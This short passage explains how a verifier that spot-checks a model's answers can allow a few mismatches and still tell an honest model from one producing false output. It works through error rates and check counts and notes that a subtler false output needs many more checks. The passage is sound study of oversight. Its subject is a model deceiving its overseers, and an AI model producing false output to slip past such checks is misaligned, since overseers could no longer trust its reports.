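The verifier could allow a few mismatches if a false output requires many more wrong answers than an honest model produces. Suppose an honest model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a false output requires at least 10 per cent wrong answers. A verifier that makes 100 checks and accepts up to four mismatches would reject the honest model about 0.3 per cent of the time and accept the false output no more than about 2.4 per cent of the time. If a false output required only 2 per cent wrong answers, the verifier would need many more checks to tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues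 call for experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.
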